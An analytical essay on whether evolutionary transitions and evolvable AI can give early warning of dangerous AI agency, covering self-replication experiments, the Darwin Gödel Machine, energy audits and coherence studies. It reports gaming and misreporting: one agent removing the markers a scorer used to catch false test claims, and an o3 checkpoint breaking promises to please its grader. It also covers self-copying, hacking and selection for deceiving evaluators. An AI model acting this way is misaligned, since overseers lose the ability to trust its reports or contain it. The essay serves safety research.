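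Teams of agents can resemble several of the five types. A team with one coordinator is centralised, and the whole team fails if the coordinator does. A group of equals that pass messages to their neighbours is more like a nerve net. Several agents that work on the same problem in parallel and correct one another come closer to lamination than the split networks did. But *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, which applies transition theory to people working with AI, warns that cooperation and shared information do not establish that a new centre of representation and control has formed. For warning purposes, a team might therefore count as one agent or just as several agents with a common task.

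Reflection is the easiest type to find and the least informative. Barron and colleagues point out that ordinary computers already have it, because they store programs in the same memory as data and can alter them, although programmers rarely use this ability. An AI agent that rewrites its own instructions or decides which other agents to start is reflective in the same sense. The important questions are which parts of itself an agent can change and whether anyone has to approve the change. These questions become more serious for systems that rewrite and copy themselves.

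A developer who wants to use architecture as a marker has to inspect the whole system, including its notes, tools, permissions and connections to other agents. Customers can add any of these after release. Inspection is harder for outsiders because companies often keep the details of their networks secret.

### Has a change of architecture come before a jump in agency?

The best candidate is the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017 for translation. Much of its appeal was that it processed all the words of a training text in parallel and so trained faster than recurrent networks. Language models that could carry out long series of actions followed some years later. This fits Barron and colleagues' pattern surprisingly well, because a change made for efficiency later made new abilities possible.

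However, the transformer removed recurrence from the network, so anyone watching for the next step on the list of five would have seen a step back. The pressures that favoured loops in brains are also much weaker on computer chips. Antikythera's *Ourselves* explains that neurons are so slow that a signal often has time to cross only a few synapses before the animal has to act, while artificial networks can run through dozens or hundreds of layers.

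Other cases count against the marker. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, has the same network architecture as the base model it was trained from. Reinforcement learning taught it to reason at length and check its own work, using a loop the base model already had. The Sokoban network also had its internal loops before training began, when it could not yet plan. In both cases the architecture made the ability possible, but training produced it, so inspecting the architecture would have given the same result before and after training.

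Monitoring AI systems for this kind of change would also have produced false alarms. Many large models now use a "mixture of experts", in which a layer contains many small networks and sends each token to only a few of them. This saves computation and looks a little like lamination, but nobody has traced a jump in agency to it.

If we count the surrounding software as part of the architecture, changes in architecture are much more closely linked to agency. Language models became agents when developers put them in a loop with tools. But the new architecture and the new agency then arrive together, so the marker gives no early warning. At the level of the network, the one promising example came years early, and nobody could have known what it meant. These are a handful of cases chosen in hindsight. A fair test would require recording predictions about new architectures before anyone trains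 them.

### Do the transitions belong on one list?

McShea and Simpson (2011), in *The miscellaneous transitions in evolution*, connect the complaint that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list is a miscellany with the intuition that people are special. They recall Mark Twain's joke that believing the world was made for people is like believing the Eiffel Tower was built for the paint on its topmost knob. Okasha and Herron (2020), in *What are the major transitions?*, respond by narrowing the definition. Okasha would keep only the cases in which free-living units combined into a larger one, which excludes every transition in cognition.

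Saberi argues that cognitive transitions can have their own definition as long as the listed transitions share properties that tend to occur together, so that studying one tells us about the others. He thinks Barron and colleagues' list qualifies because each item is a change in computational architecture that efficiency could explain.

The later items seem to fit that description less well. The first four types describe how a nervous system is connected, but the fifth describes what it can represent. That is closer to an ability, and Barron and colleagues objected to basing a list on abilities. They also warn against lists that favour uniquely human traits, yet their own list ends with a type they attribute only to humans. Nejad Kourki, who shares their interest in structure, finds that the first two transitions match stages in the growth of structural complexity and that the last three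 match only loosely.

The dispute affects whether these transitions can help provide early warning. If they share a cause, we can reason from past transitions to the next, and it would make sense to ask which architecture will follow the ones AI systems have now. If the list is just a collection of important events, it provides no basis for such a forecast.

*Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* raises a different problem by questioning the assumption that very different brains can carry out the same general cognitive processes. The paper criticizes comparisons of abilities such as insight and self-control, so comparing wiring avoids part of the criticism. But a circuit's function still depends on the body it serves. A fly uses some of its loops to steady its view of the world as it turns, which a language model does not have. We can find loops in both, but a loop's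 function in the fly is a poor guide to its function in the model.

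## Self-maintenance, reproduction and evolvable AI

A bacterium has no nervous system, so none of the five architectures describes it. It still finds food, rebuilds its own parts and multiplies, and some bacteria kill people. Several writers conclude from examples like this that a machine could become dangerous by keeping itself running and copying itself, even with little intelligence. *Robot Evolution*, a paper on the ethics of robots that evolve, argues that animal-level intelligence could be enough for such robots to do significant harm, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do.

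### Agency as self-maintenance

Intelligence alone gives a system no reason to do anything, according to Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*. Hossaini therefore thinks machines are more likely to become a threat by acquiring the kind of agency that organisms have than by becoming superintelligent. The definition of that agency comes from the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. An autonomous agent, in this sense, meets three conditions:

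1. It is autocatalytic, meaning that it produces the compounds its own chemistry needs to keep going.
2. It can reproduce.
3. It captures energy and uses it to run at least one work cycle, a process that does physical work and returns to its starting state, ready to run again.

AI textbooks define an agent much more broadly than Kauffman does, as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger meets this definition, but it doesn't build its own parts or make copies of itself. A bacterium meets all three of Kauffman's conditions, while a virus is inert outside a living cell. Current AI systems pursue goals that people assign to them, whereas an organism's first task is to maintain itself.

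Hossaini argues that organisms can do a lot without intelligence. A single-celled slime mould, for example, tackled a notoriously hard mathematical problem by changing shape in response to light. Bees solve counting tasks without a concept of number, because the way they fly past a target makes counting easy. In 1998, researchers described a crude robot with a simple neural network that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects, helped by its limited vision and movement. Hossaini argues that if such a robot could also make its own replacements, it could cause widespread harm without intelligence, like smallpox or zebra mussels.

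These examples show that simple systems can solve hard problems, but not that the ability comes from metabolism. Researchers reproduced the slime mould's and the bees' solutions in digital systems, which have no metabolism, and the artificial version of the bee needed only four neurons. Smallpox is an awkward example because it is a virus and so doesn't meet Kauffman's definition. The rabies virus and the Morris worm don't meet it either. Serious harm therefore doesn't require biological autonomy, and a developer who watched only for autonomy would miss some of the best examples of harm without intelligence.

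### What an energy audit would detect

Hossaini proposes engineering standards to stop machines from taking energy directly from their environment, and energy audits of digital systems to detect agency that emerges by accident. A Search for Emergent Agency on the Internet, modelled on the search for alien radio signals, would look for unusual flows of energy and information. If an agent were found, methods from epidemiology could help contain it. Hossaini thinks such agents might already exist on the internet, but says that nobody knows.

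The standards are easiest to apply to robots, though a solar-powered lawnmower would break them. They are harder to apply to software, which doesn't gather energy. A data centre buys the electricity, and the program runs for as long as a customer pays to rent the computer.

| How the program gets its computing | What the electricity data would show | What could reveal a problem |
|---|---|---|
| A customer rents it, and the program also does work nobody asked for | An ordinary job | Records of the program's actions |
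| The program uses computers without permission | Extra load, if there is enough of it | Comparing running jobs with approved ones |
| The program obtains money and rents computers itself | An ordinary job | Tracing the account to a responsible person |

The extra load would also be hard to detect. A server with eight AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, or 0.01% of the load of a 100-megawatt data centre. When auditors did find unexplained load, it would often come from criminals mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines. An energy audit would therefore raise false alarms and miss an agent that paid its bills.

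An audit of responsibility would be more useful. For each running agent, it would record who started it, who pays for it, and whether it would stop if that person stopped paying. The last item is the closest software equivalent of Kauffman's energy condition, because it shows whether the system's own actions secure the resources it runs on. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) uses a similar idea in its model of AI systems that design their successors, where a program's fitness is the amount of computing that humans allocate to its descendants. A program could therefore gain resources just by impressing the people who control the budget, and its electricity use would look normal.

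### Can anyone test for biological agency?

Some biologists doubt that biological agency is a useful scientific concept. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) criticise the claim that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They find no evidence that this idea could advance experimental research. If biologists say that a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing, they still can't predict when healing will fail or know what to measure. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (*Is Life Just Different?*, 2026) that we can't test whether an organism devises its own goals unless it can report its mental states.

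The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, replied in the same article that agency is a physical outcome of natural processes and that its existence is a testable hypothesis. In *A Response to 'Biological Agency'*, Ball says that they made a category error. On this view, agency is something for mechanistic explanations to explain, as photosynthesis is, rather than a rival to them. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares but doesn't predict which way a particular hare will turn.

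So far the critics are right that there is little to test. A sympathetic essay in Quanta Magazine concedes that nobody yet has a theory of agency that could support a research programme. But this only partly weakens Hossaini's proposal, because we can check whether a machine captures energy, makes its own parts and reproduces, whether or not we call that combination "agency". We can't test Hossaini's further claim that agency of this kind is "spontaneous and innovative".

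Requiring self-reports would also work badly for AI, because language models can describe goals fluently whether or not they have them. Outcome devaluation, by contrast, provides evidence about a rat's goals without any self-report. DiFrisco and Gawne more helpfully attribute goal-directedness in organisms without complex minds to natural selection. If they are right, we should look at what kind of selection acts on AI systems.

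### Evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, the April 2026 article in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, take this approach. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Evolution needs four things, each of which has a counterpart in AI:

- Multiplication: a system copies itself, or someone copies it.
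- Heredity: the copies keep the original's weights, prompts, memories or code.
- Variation: fine-tuning, merging or rewriting makes some copies different.
- Selection: some variants get copied more than others.

By this standard, ordinary AI models already evolve. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out that people copy them, modify them and reuse the ones that work best. The same is true of languages and technologies, so the four conditions alone can't serve as a warning.

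Müller and colleagues therefore distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, humans decide which variants succeed and control their reproduction, as they do with cattle. In the ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the criteria, and variants succeed by being good at spreading. Müller and colleagues expect this second scenario to produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

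Their best evidence comes from digital evolution. According to adaptivesoftware's *The artificial life lesson*, the biologist Tom Ray wrote Tierra, a virtual computer with about thirty instructions, in 1990. Programs in it copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and Ray gave them no other target. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that some programs became parasites, losing their own copying code and using their neighbours' instead. The hosts evolved resistance, and new programs evolved that exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, followed by cheats that took advantage of them.

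Tierra supports the claim that selfish behaviour can evolve without intelligence. It is weaker evidence of danger, because the programs ran on a virtual computer and could affect nothing outside it. In more than thirty years, none of them has developed anything like general competence. The harm a replicator can do depends on what it can access as well as how it evolves.

Müller and colleagues conclude that the ability to evolve greater complexity may be a more important milestone than human-level intelligence, which they call an arbitrary threshold. Harm doesn't require a hostile goal. Cyanobacteria made the atmosphere poisonous to much of the life around them by releasing oxygen. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains the argument, AI and people share resources, so an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert some that people need.

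Imperfect control could make matters worse by selecting for resistance. Suppose one copy in 10,000 is a variant that is harder to find. Each clean-up removes 99% of ordinary copies but only 50% of the variants, and the survivors then multiply at equal rates. The ratio of variants to ordinary copies grows 50-fold with each clean-up, so after three the variants make up about 93% of the population. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in the same way, but AI could adapt faster because developers or the systems themselves can redesign the next version instead of waiting for random mutations.

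According to The Brighter Side of News, the article also identifies two thresholds that AI has not clearly crossed: humans still maintain the systems, and deployment policies limit open-ended evolution. These conditions are separate, as *Exonuclease Ribozyme Encoded in a Circular Genome*, a paper on the origin of life, notes about NASA's working definition of life, which combines self-sustainment with the capacity for Darwinian evolution. An individual can sustain itself, but only a population or lineage can evolve. A mule maintains itself but almost never has offspring, while a virus evolves but depends on its host for everything else. An AI lineage could evolve while people continued to pay for all its computing, and Hossaini's test would not detect it.

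### Domesticated or feral?

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks this danger is real but much further off. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), he and Simon Friederich argued that AI evolution resembles domestication, because people select systems for obedience and helpfulness. They accepted, however, that superintelligent AIs that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. Boudry replied to the new article in Quillette with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and he goes through the objections in detail in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

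Müller and colleagues note that breeding larger fruit and calmer cattle doesn't undermine a farmer's control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which could undermine their control. Boudry replies that chess programs have long surpassed every human player and are no harder to control. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a chess program can only choose chess moves. An AI agent with access to email, money and code has many more ways to use an improvement in ability.

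Another objection is that no single breeder is in charge. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can modify the model, and some people will select for engagement, filter evasion or skill at attacking computers. Boudry compares these people to medieval farmers, who bred crops without central coordination. A criminal who selects for offensive ability is still a breeder, and in Boudry's view the resulting harm comes from human intentions, not blind evolution. That is a fair point about causes, and such a system may be misused without having dangerous agency. But if the criminal later lost control of the system, it would go feral with traits that make it hard to remove.

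Domestication is also reversible. *Getting Back to Nature* reviews domesticated animals and plants that have returned to the wild, "sometimes to humans' great frustration". Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, but predicts an arms race with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. That prediction would be less reassuring if attackers improved faster than defenders could respond.

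### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The two sides disagree most concretely about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, it picks one as a parent, has a language model write a new version of its code, and tests that version on programming problems. Agents that score well are more likely to be picked. Because the agents write code, an improvement can also make them better at improving themselves. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on one set of real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%.

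Müller and colleagues see such systems as moving closer to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry classifies this one as breeding, because people chose the tests that determine which agents reproduce, and no agent reproduces in the wild. Boudry is right about the second point, since the system runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what its agents can affect.

Breeding can still produce unwanted traits, because a selection criterion set by people can favour an agent that defeats the measurement. In a separate experiment, the developers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests, but one agent got a high score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false claims.

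Harris's model shows how this could continue over generations. Suppose an AI's fitness is its real usefulness plus whatever it gains by fooling its evaluators. A design with a usefulness of 8 that deceives nobody gets 8 units of computing for its descendants. Another with a usefulness of 7 that gains 3 by deception gets 10, so it leaves more descendants despite being less useful. Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a faithful, self-preserving copy, fitness approaches its highest reachable value. Selection then favours both usefulness and deception. Without those assumptions, fitness may not rise at all.

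Harris suggests basing reproduction on an objective task instead of human judgement. This isn't enough if the system can alter the scoring, as the agent that removed the markers shows. The model leaves out communication among AIs and adaptation to what humans do, both of which could matter in practice.

### The authors' answer

In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry defended their broader argument without returning to the Darwin Gödel Machine. They say that breeding can go wrong because developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Even many tests can indeed miss such failures. If 1,000 independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, or about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

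Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged dogs by their outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But a flaw in a widely used model is present in every copy at once, so it can harm many more people than a badly bred dog, which can bite only those near it.

Müller and colleagues also argue that AI systems could use deception to gain leverage over people and eventually to reproduce. Boudry disagrees, saying that a deployed language model has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone because its future copies don't depend on the result. A moth with misleading wing patterns does gain, because its genes spread if the patterns work. Boudry's argument is a good reason to doubt that current models have evolved selfish goals. It is less relevant to an early warning, because the o3 checkpoint that broke its promises to please its grader didn't need a stake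 in its own reproduction. Boudry accepts that even the appearance of deception can be worrying.

Finally, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the downsides of precautions, and cites the harm done by opposition to nuclear energy and genetically modified crops. Both sides support banning the release of self-replicating agents, but they still disagree, mostly about how close such agents are.

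### Measured self-replication

Several groups have tested whether AI systems can copy themselves. In *Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems Achieve Self-Replication with No Human Intervention* (2025), Pan and colleagues reported that 11 of 32 systems succeeded at least some of the time. One of the 11 had only 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. In some cases a system copied itself without being explicitly told to. More capable models generally did better.

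The main limitation is that the experimenters supplied the computers and software. A system also has to read its own weights to copy them, which an agent that uses a company's model over the internet normally can't do. Making one copy in a laboratory is also much easier than keeping a growing population running while people try to shut it down.

RepliBench (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into 20 families of tasks. The best of five models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the families, but on only 9 of the 20 when the institute used the hardest version of each. This is a generous standard, since a model with a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt would meet it. The institute concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication, although they could do many of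 the component tasks and were improving quickly. In December 2025 it reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. It had seen no spontaneous attempts to self-replicate and thought any attempt would be unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

A model's success rates on individual steps can also overstate its chance of completing the whole task. If replication took four independent steps and a model managed each 60% of the time, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. Repeated attempts would raise that figure.

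A newer result weakens the assumption that a system needs its developer's help. Müller and colleagues cite *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) as evidence that models can copy themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. According to The Brighter Side of News, their April article had said that known agents were incapable of full self-replication. The two statements are compatible if "full" includes obtaining resources and surviving without help, but the gap between what models have been shown to do and full self-replication is narrowing.

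These experiments also complicate the idea that agency will come before intelligence. Bacteria reproduced for billions of years before any animal could plan, whereas AI systems have become able to copy themselves largely by getting better at general computer work. Pan and colleagues' smallest successful model shows that self-copying doesn't take human-level ability, but it takes far more skill than a bacterium has. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the self-copying seen so far did not result from evolution. Exact copies don't evolve, so a self-copying system would still need a source of inherited variation to evolve.

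### Five properties and a worked example

Regulators need a way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to require controls. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes assessing the model together with its tools, memory and surrounding software. Rana and Singh ask "Can this system become a lineage?" instead of the usual question of how capable the model is. We can apply their assessment, which covers five properties, to the Darwin Gödel Machine.

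| Property | In the Darwin Gödel Machine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or creation of new instances | It produces new agents automatically, but only while its developers run it | Partial |
| Inheritance of prompts, memories, tools, code or policies | The archive stores each agent's code, and descendants start from it | Present |
| Ways to produce variation | A language model rewrites the code | Present |
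| Selection pressure | Scores on programming tests affect which agents become parents | Present |
| Access to the outside environment | Agents use programming tools inside a sandbox | Limited |

Three properties are fully present, yet the system poses little danger while it stays in its sandbox, so simply counting properties would give a false alarm. The two weaker results matter most, because access to outside resources and replication without approval would turn a breeder scenario into an ecosystem. Giving the same system a budget and letting it rent computers would make it much riskier without changing its score on the programming tests.

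Rana and Singh's example is Continual Harness, an agent that revises its prompt, sub-agents, skills and memory during one continuous run. It has inheritance and variation as they define them. But they do not describe the whole agent being copied, so it may be a single system that changes over time and not yet a population that can evolve.

They would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, showing which prompts, memories, tools, model merges and reward models each version came from. They also list conditions for release:

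- The agent can't acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision.
- Each variant carries a digital signature, and the developer can revoke it.
- The agent runs in a sandbox, and an independent system logs its high-risk actions.
- The agent passes shutdown tests, set in advance, under conditions unlike those of its training.

Rana and Singh call these thresholds, but most are rules that a developer either follows or breaks. They don't specify how much of each property is too much. Epidemiology offers a number that could help, the average count of new copies that each existing copy produces:

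R = attempts per copy × chance that an attempt succeeds.

Suppose each unauthorised copy tries to copy itself four times before someone shuts it down. If 20% of attempts succeed, R (the average number of new copies each copy makes) is 0.8, and a lineage averages five copies in total, including the first, before it dies out. If 30% succeed, R is 1.2, and the twentieth generation has on average about 38 copies for each original. A modest improvement in the model or lapse in security could therefore turn an incident that would have ended by itself into one that grows.

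A developer could estimate R in a closed test network and lower it by shutting copies down sooner. Keeping R below 1 would not remove the risk, because each copy made before the lineage dies out could be a variant with a higher R. The estimate should therefore include modified versions of the agent as well as exact copies.

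## Whether the markers appear before dangerous capability

In animals, most transition markers appeared hundreds of millions of years before language, science or weapons. Anyone who expects similarly early warning from AI is assuming that machines acquire abilities in roughly the order that animals did, and so far they haven't.

### Language first, action later

| Ability, in the order it evolved | In animals | In language models and the agents built on them |
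|---|---|---|
| Learning new associations within a lifetime | Perhaps 600 million years ago | From a few examples in a prompt, by 2020 |
| Control of a body | More than 500 million years ago | Still developing in 2026 |
| Pursuing a goal through many steps | Long before humans | A few minutes' worth of work in 2023, about a day's worth in 2026 |
| Language | Probably within the last million years | First |
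| Expert knowledge | The last few thousand years | Professional exams by 2023 |

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 performed at human level on a wide range of professional and academic exams, as Barandiaran and Almendros note in *Transforming Agency* (2024). But when GPT-4 worked alone on software tasks, its success rate fell to 50% on those that take a professional only about four minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). No animal has had this combination of abilities. In organisms, agency came long before intelligence, as Hossaini claims, but language models reversed the order because they learned from text written by people, who already had agency. GPT-3, an earlier model, was trained on the equivalent of about two million books.

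The reversal doesn't hold for every AI system, because the order depends on what a system learns from. AlphaZero pursued a goal, winning at chess, without any language. A future system that learned mostly from acting in the world might come closer to the animal sequence.

Some parts of the evolutionary order should hold in any system. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent competent at goals that take many steps must contain a world model, so under their assumptions the world model can't develop after the competence. But if a step came first in evolution only because our ancestors happened to need it first, it may not come first in AI.

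### Are language models agents at all?

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models are not autonomous agents. They accept that these models qualify comfortably on one common view of the mind, which equates thinking with drawing inferences from representations of the world. They prefer theories that start from living bodies, and they take three conditions from those theories:

- Individuality: an agent is the product of its own activity. An organism keeps rebuilding itself, but answering a prompt neither makes a language model nor changes it.
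- Normativity: an agent generates its own norms or goals. A language model gets them from training and from the user.
- Interactional asymmetry: an agent starts and sustains its dealings with its environment. A language model waits for a prompt, so it meets this condition only in part.

They describe ChatGPT as "a library-that-talks". They compare GPT, the model behind it, to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs, because GPT has no internal memory. They also consider the software that turns such a model into an agent by adding memory, planning, self-checking, tools and other agents.

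When they wrote, agents scored far below humans on tests of extended action. One reason they give is that small errors build up when no person is there to catch them. If an agent gets 98% of its steps right and any mistake ruins the job, it will complete a 34-step job only about half the time. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.2% would extend this to about 346 steps. A modest gain in reliability at each step can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish.

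Barandiaran and Almendros left it open whether such systems would come to perform as if they were genuine agents. They now do so on many software tasks, and they can work for hours after a single instruction, which weakens the third objection. The first two objections have weakened less. Models now help make their successors, for instance by generating training data, but an ordinary model still doesn't maintain itself. The o3 checkpoint that favoured its grader had a goal that nobody assigned, though it came from training and not from any need of the model's own.

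The conditions are too strict to serve as a warning. An agent that misuses a company's accounts does the same damage whether or not its goals are its own in this sense. A developer who waited for all three conditions to be met would probably still be waiting long after the harm began.

### How hard was each step?

Evolution might still tell us how difficult each ability is to produce, and so how soon to expect it in machines. Several writers have argued that since a blind process produced human intelligence, engineers should manage it before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out a flaw in this argument. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who asks how easily it evolves lives on a planet where it did. Because of this observer selection effect, our existence can't by itself show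 that intelligence was easy to evolve.

How much the evolutionary record can show depends on an unsettled question about probability. Under the self-indication assumption, we should reason as if we were drawn at random from all possible observers. This favours theories with many observers, and therefore the view that intelligence evolves easily, almost before we look at any evidence. The details of the record matter much more under the self-sampling assumption, which has us reason as if we were drawn only from the observers who actually exist. Shulman and Bostrom find that the record is consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, but rules out many particular ways it could have been hard.

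Repeated evolution provides some of the better evidence, because humans could only ask the question if their own ancestors had become intelligent, whether or not octopuses had. In slides on the subject, Shulman gives three possible explanations for why octopuses, crows and elephants all became intelligent from an ancestor something like a flatworm. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from such an ancestor. There may be a hard step between those animals and us. Or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible nervous system, in which case the lucky step happened before the lineages split and they all inherited the result.

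If unlimited associative learning (UAL) evolved three times, it was probably not very hard to reach once nervous systems existed. Language evolved only once, so we can infer much less about how hard it was to reach. Its late arrival is also partly a selection effect, because a species that evolved language earlier would also have asked about it earlier, and it would still have looked recent.

Difficulty for evolution is in any case a poor guide to difficulty for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing needed to simulate the evolution of nervous systems within a year:

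1. There are about 10^19 insects. Giving each the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly makes 10^24, and a tenfold allowance for other animals makes 10^25.
2. To fit a billion years into one year, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life.
3. Depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is, this takes between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second.

Over a year, even the lowest figure comes to about 3 × 10^38 operations. They thought that avoiding evolution's inefficiencies might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and had no good way to choose among these. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, a million billion times fewer than the lowest figure. GPT-3 was far from generally intelligent, but it could write fluently. Engineers had trained it on text that people had already written, a shortcut to language that was not open to evolution.

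### Do coherent goals come with intelligence?

Dangerous agency requires a system to pursue goals fairly consistently. If more intelligent systems do this more consistently, the danger should grow with general capability. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that more intelligent systems are instead less consistent. One group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by how coherent their behaviour is. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence.

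These rankings are opinions, and they may reflect how much people know. Most of us can list the contradictions of a famous person or a large company but not those of an ant. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study that includes Sohl-Dickstein among its authors, therefore measured coherence directly in language models. They gave a model the same task many times and split its errors into two parts:

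error = bias² + variance, and error-incoherence = variance ÷ error.

Suppose two agents are each meant to leave an account balance unchanged. One removes £3 every time, and the other adds or removes £3 at random. Both have an average squared error of 9. Only the first agent, whose error is all bias, looks like a system with a goal. Its incoherence is 0, while the second agent's is 1 because its error is all variance.

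Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and safety questionnaires, mostly with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Because harder questions also take longer, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were about equally coherent or less so, though that trend was noisy.

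They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is somewhat reassuring, but incoherence is only a share of total error, so it doesn't show how much bias remains. If a model's incoherence rose from 50% to 80% while its total error fell from 100 to 10, its bias would fall from 50 to 2. If its total error stayed at 100, its bias would fall only to 20.

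The measure can also class a deliberate act as noise. Suppose an agent leaks a document in one run out of 100, each time for the same reason. If we score a leak as 1 and anything else as 0, the bias term is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0099, so the behaviour counts as 99% incoherent. An agent that acted only when it saw a good opportunity could produce this pattern. To distinguish such leaks from accidents, a tester would have to check whether they occur in similar circumstances.

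Mazeika and colleagues reached a different result in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They had models choose between outcomes in many scenarios and tested whether a single utility function could explain the choices. More capable models appeared to have more consistent preferences.

Both results can be right, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still act erratically over a long task. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment supports this, since the models they tested had coherent rankings that made no detectable difference to how well they worked. Stated preferences could therefore become coherent years before they influence much behaviour. Their coherence would then give a long lead time, unless they never came to influence behaviour, in which case it would be a false alarm.

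### Sudden gains

A marker may also fail because the ability it is supposed to precede appears suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which were absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models scored near zero until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of this suddenness came from the scoring. Suppose a model has to get ten digits right and gets no credit for a partly correct answer. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, it will get 0.1% of the answers right, rising to 11% at 80% per digit and 60% at 95%. Steady improvement per digit can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score.

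This was a good objection to the idea that abilities appear unpredictably, but it is less reassuring about danger. Breaking into a computer network also takes many steps, and the whole attempt fails if any one of them fails. The jump in what the system can accomplish is therefore real, even though a tester who measured each step could have predicted it. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning a smaller model on a task can bring out an ability that would otherwise appear only in a larger one. They used this to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing would have the ability.

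Recent progress has been fast, but mostly without huge jumps. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that progress on several capability measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, though it may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check. A forecaster who assumes a steady pace can still be badly wrong. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would handle software tasks of about 24 hours. By early March, the estimate for a new model had already reached 12 hours, up from about five, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

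### Critical slowing down

"Early warning" has a separate, statistical meaning in the study of lakes, climates and other systems that can tip from one state into another. As such a system approaches a tipping point, it often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. This is critical slowing down, and Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed it as a general warning signal in 2009. The simplest model is

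x(t + 1) = a·x(t) + noise,

where x is the distance from the normal state and a is the fraction of it that remains after one step. As a approaches 1, each value resembles the previous one more closely, and the variance, which equals the noise variance divided by (1 − a²), grows. When a is 0.5, half of a disturbance disappears in a single step and the variance is 1.3 times that of the noise. When a is 0.99, the same recovery takes 69 steps and the variance is 50 times that of the noise.

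The method has worked in a real ecosystem. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a Wisconsin lake and reported in 2011 that warning signals had appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing. But the method requires that the system be near a stable state, that the pressure on it change slowly compared with its recovery, and that the stable state weaken gradually. A large enough shock can tip a system without its recovery slowing first, and a rise in outside noise can produce a false alarm.

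Successive AI models meet these conditions poorly. Each is a separate system with different data and a different design, so a series of releases doesn't show one system gradually approaching a tipping point. A single training run fits better, because a developer can measure the same model thousands of times as it trains.

The closest experiments concern "grokking", in which a small network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly starts to get new ones right. In 2023 Pascal Notsawo and colleagues found that certain oscillations early in training predicted whether a network would eventually grok. These oscillations are a warning sign in the training dynamics, but the experiment did not test for slower recovery. In the same year Neel Nanda and colleagues studied the inside of a network learning a form of clock arithmetic and found that the mechanism for the general solution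 developed gradually before performance jumped. They knew what to measure because they had already worked out how the finished network solved the problem, which nobody could do for an ability that no network has yet shown.

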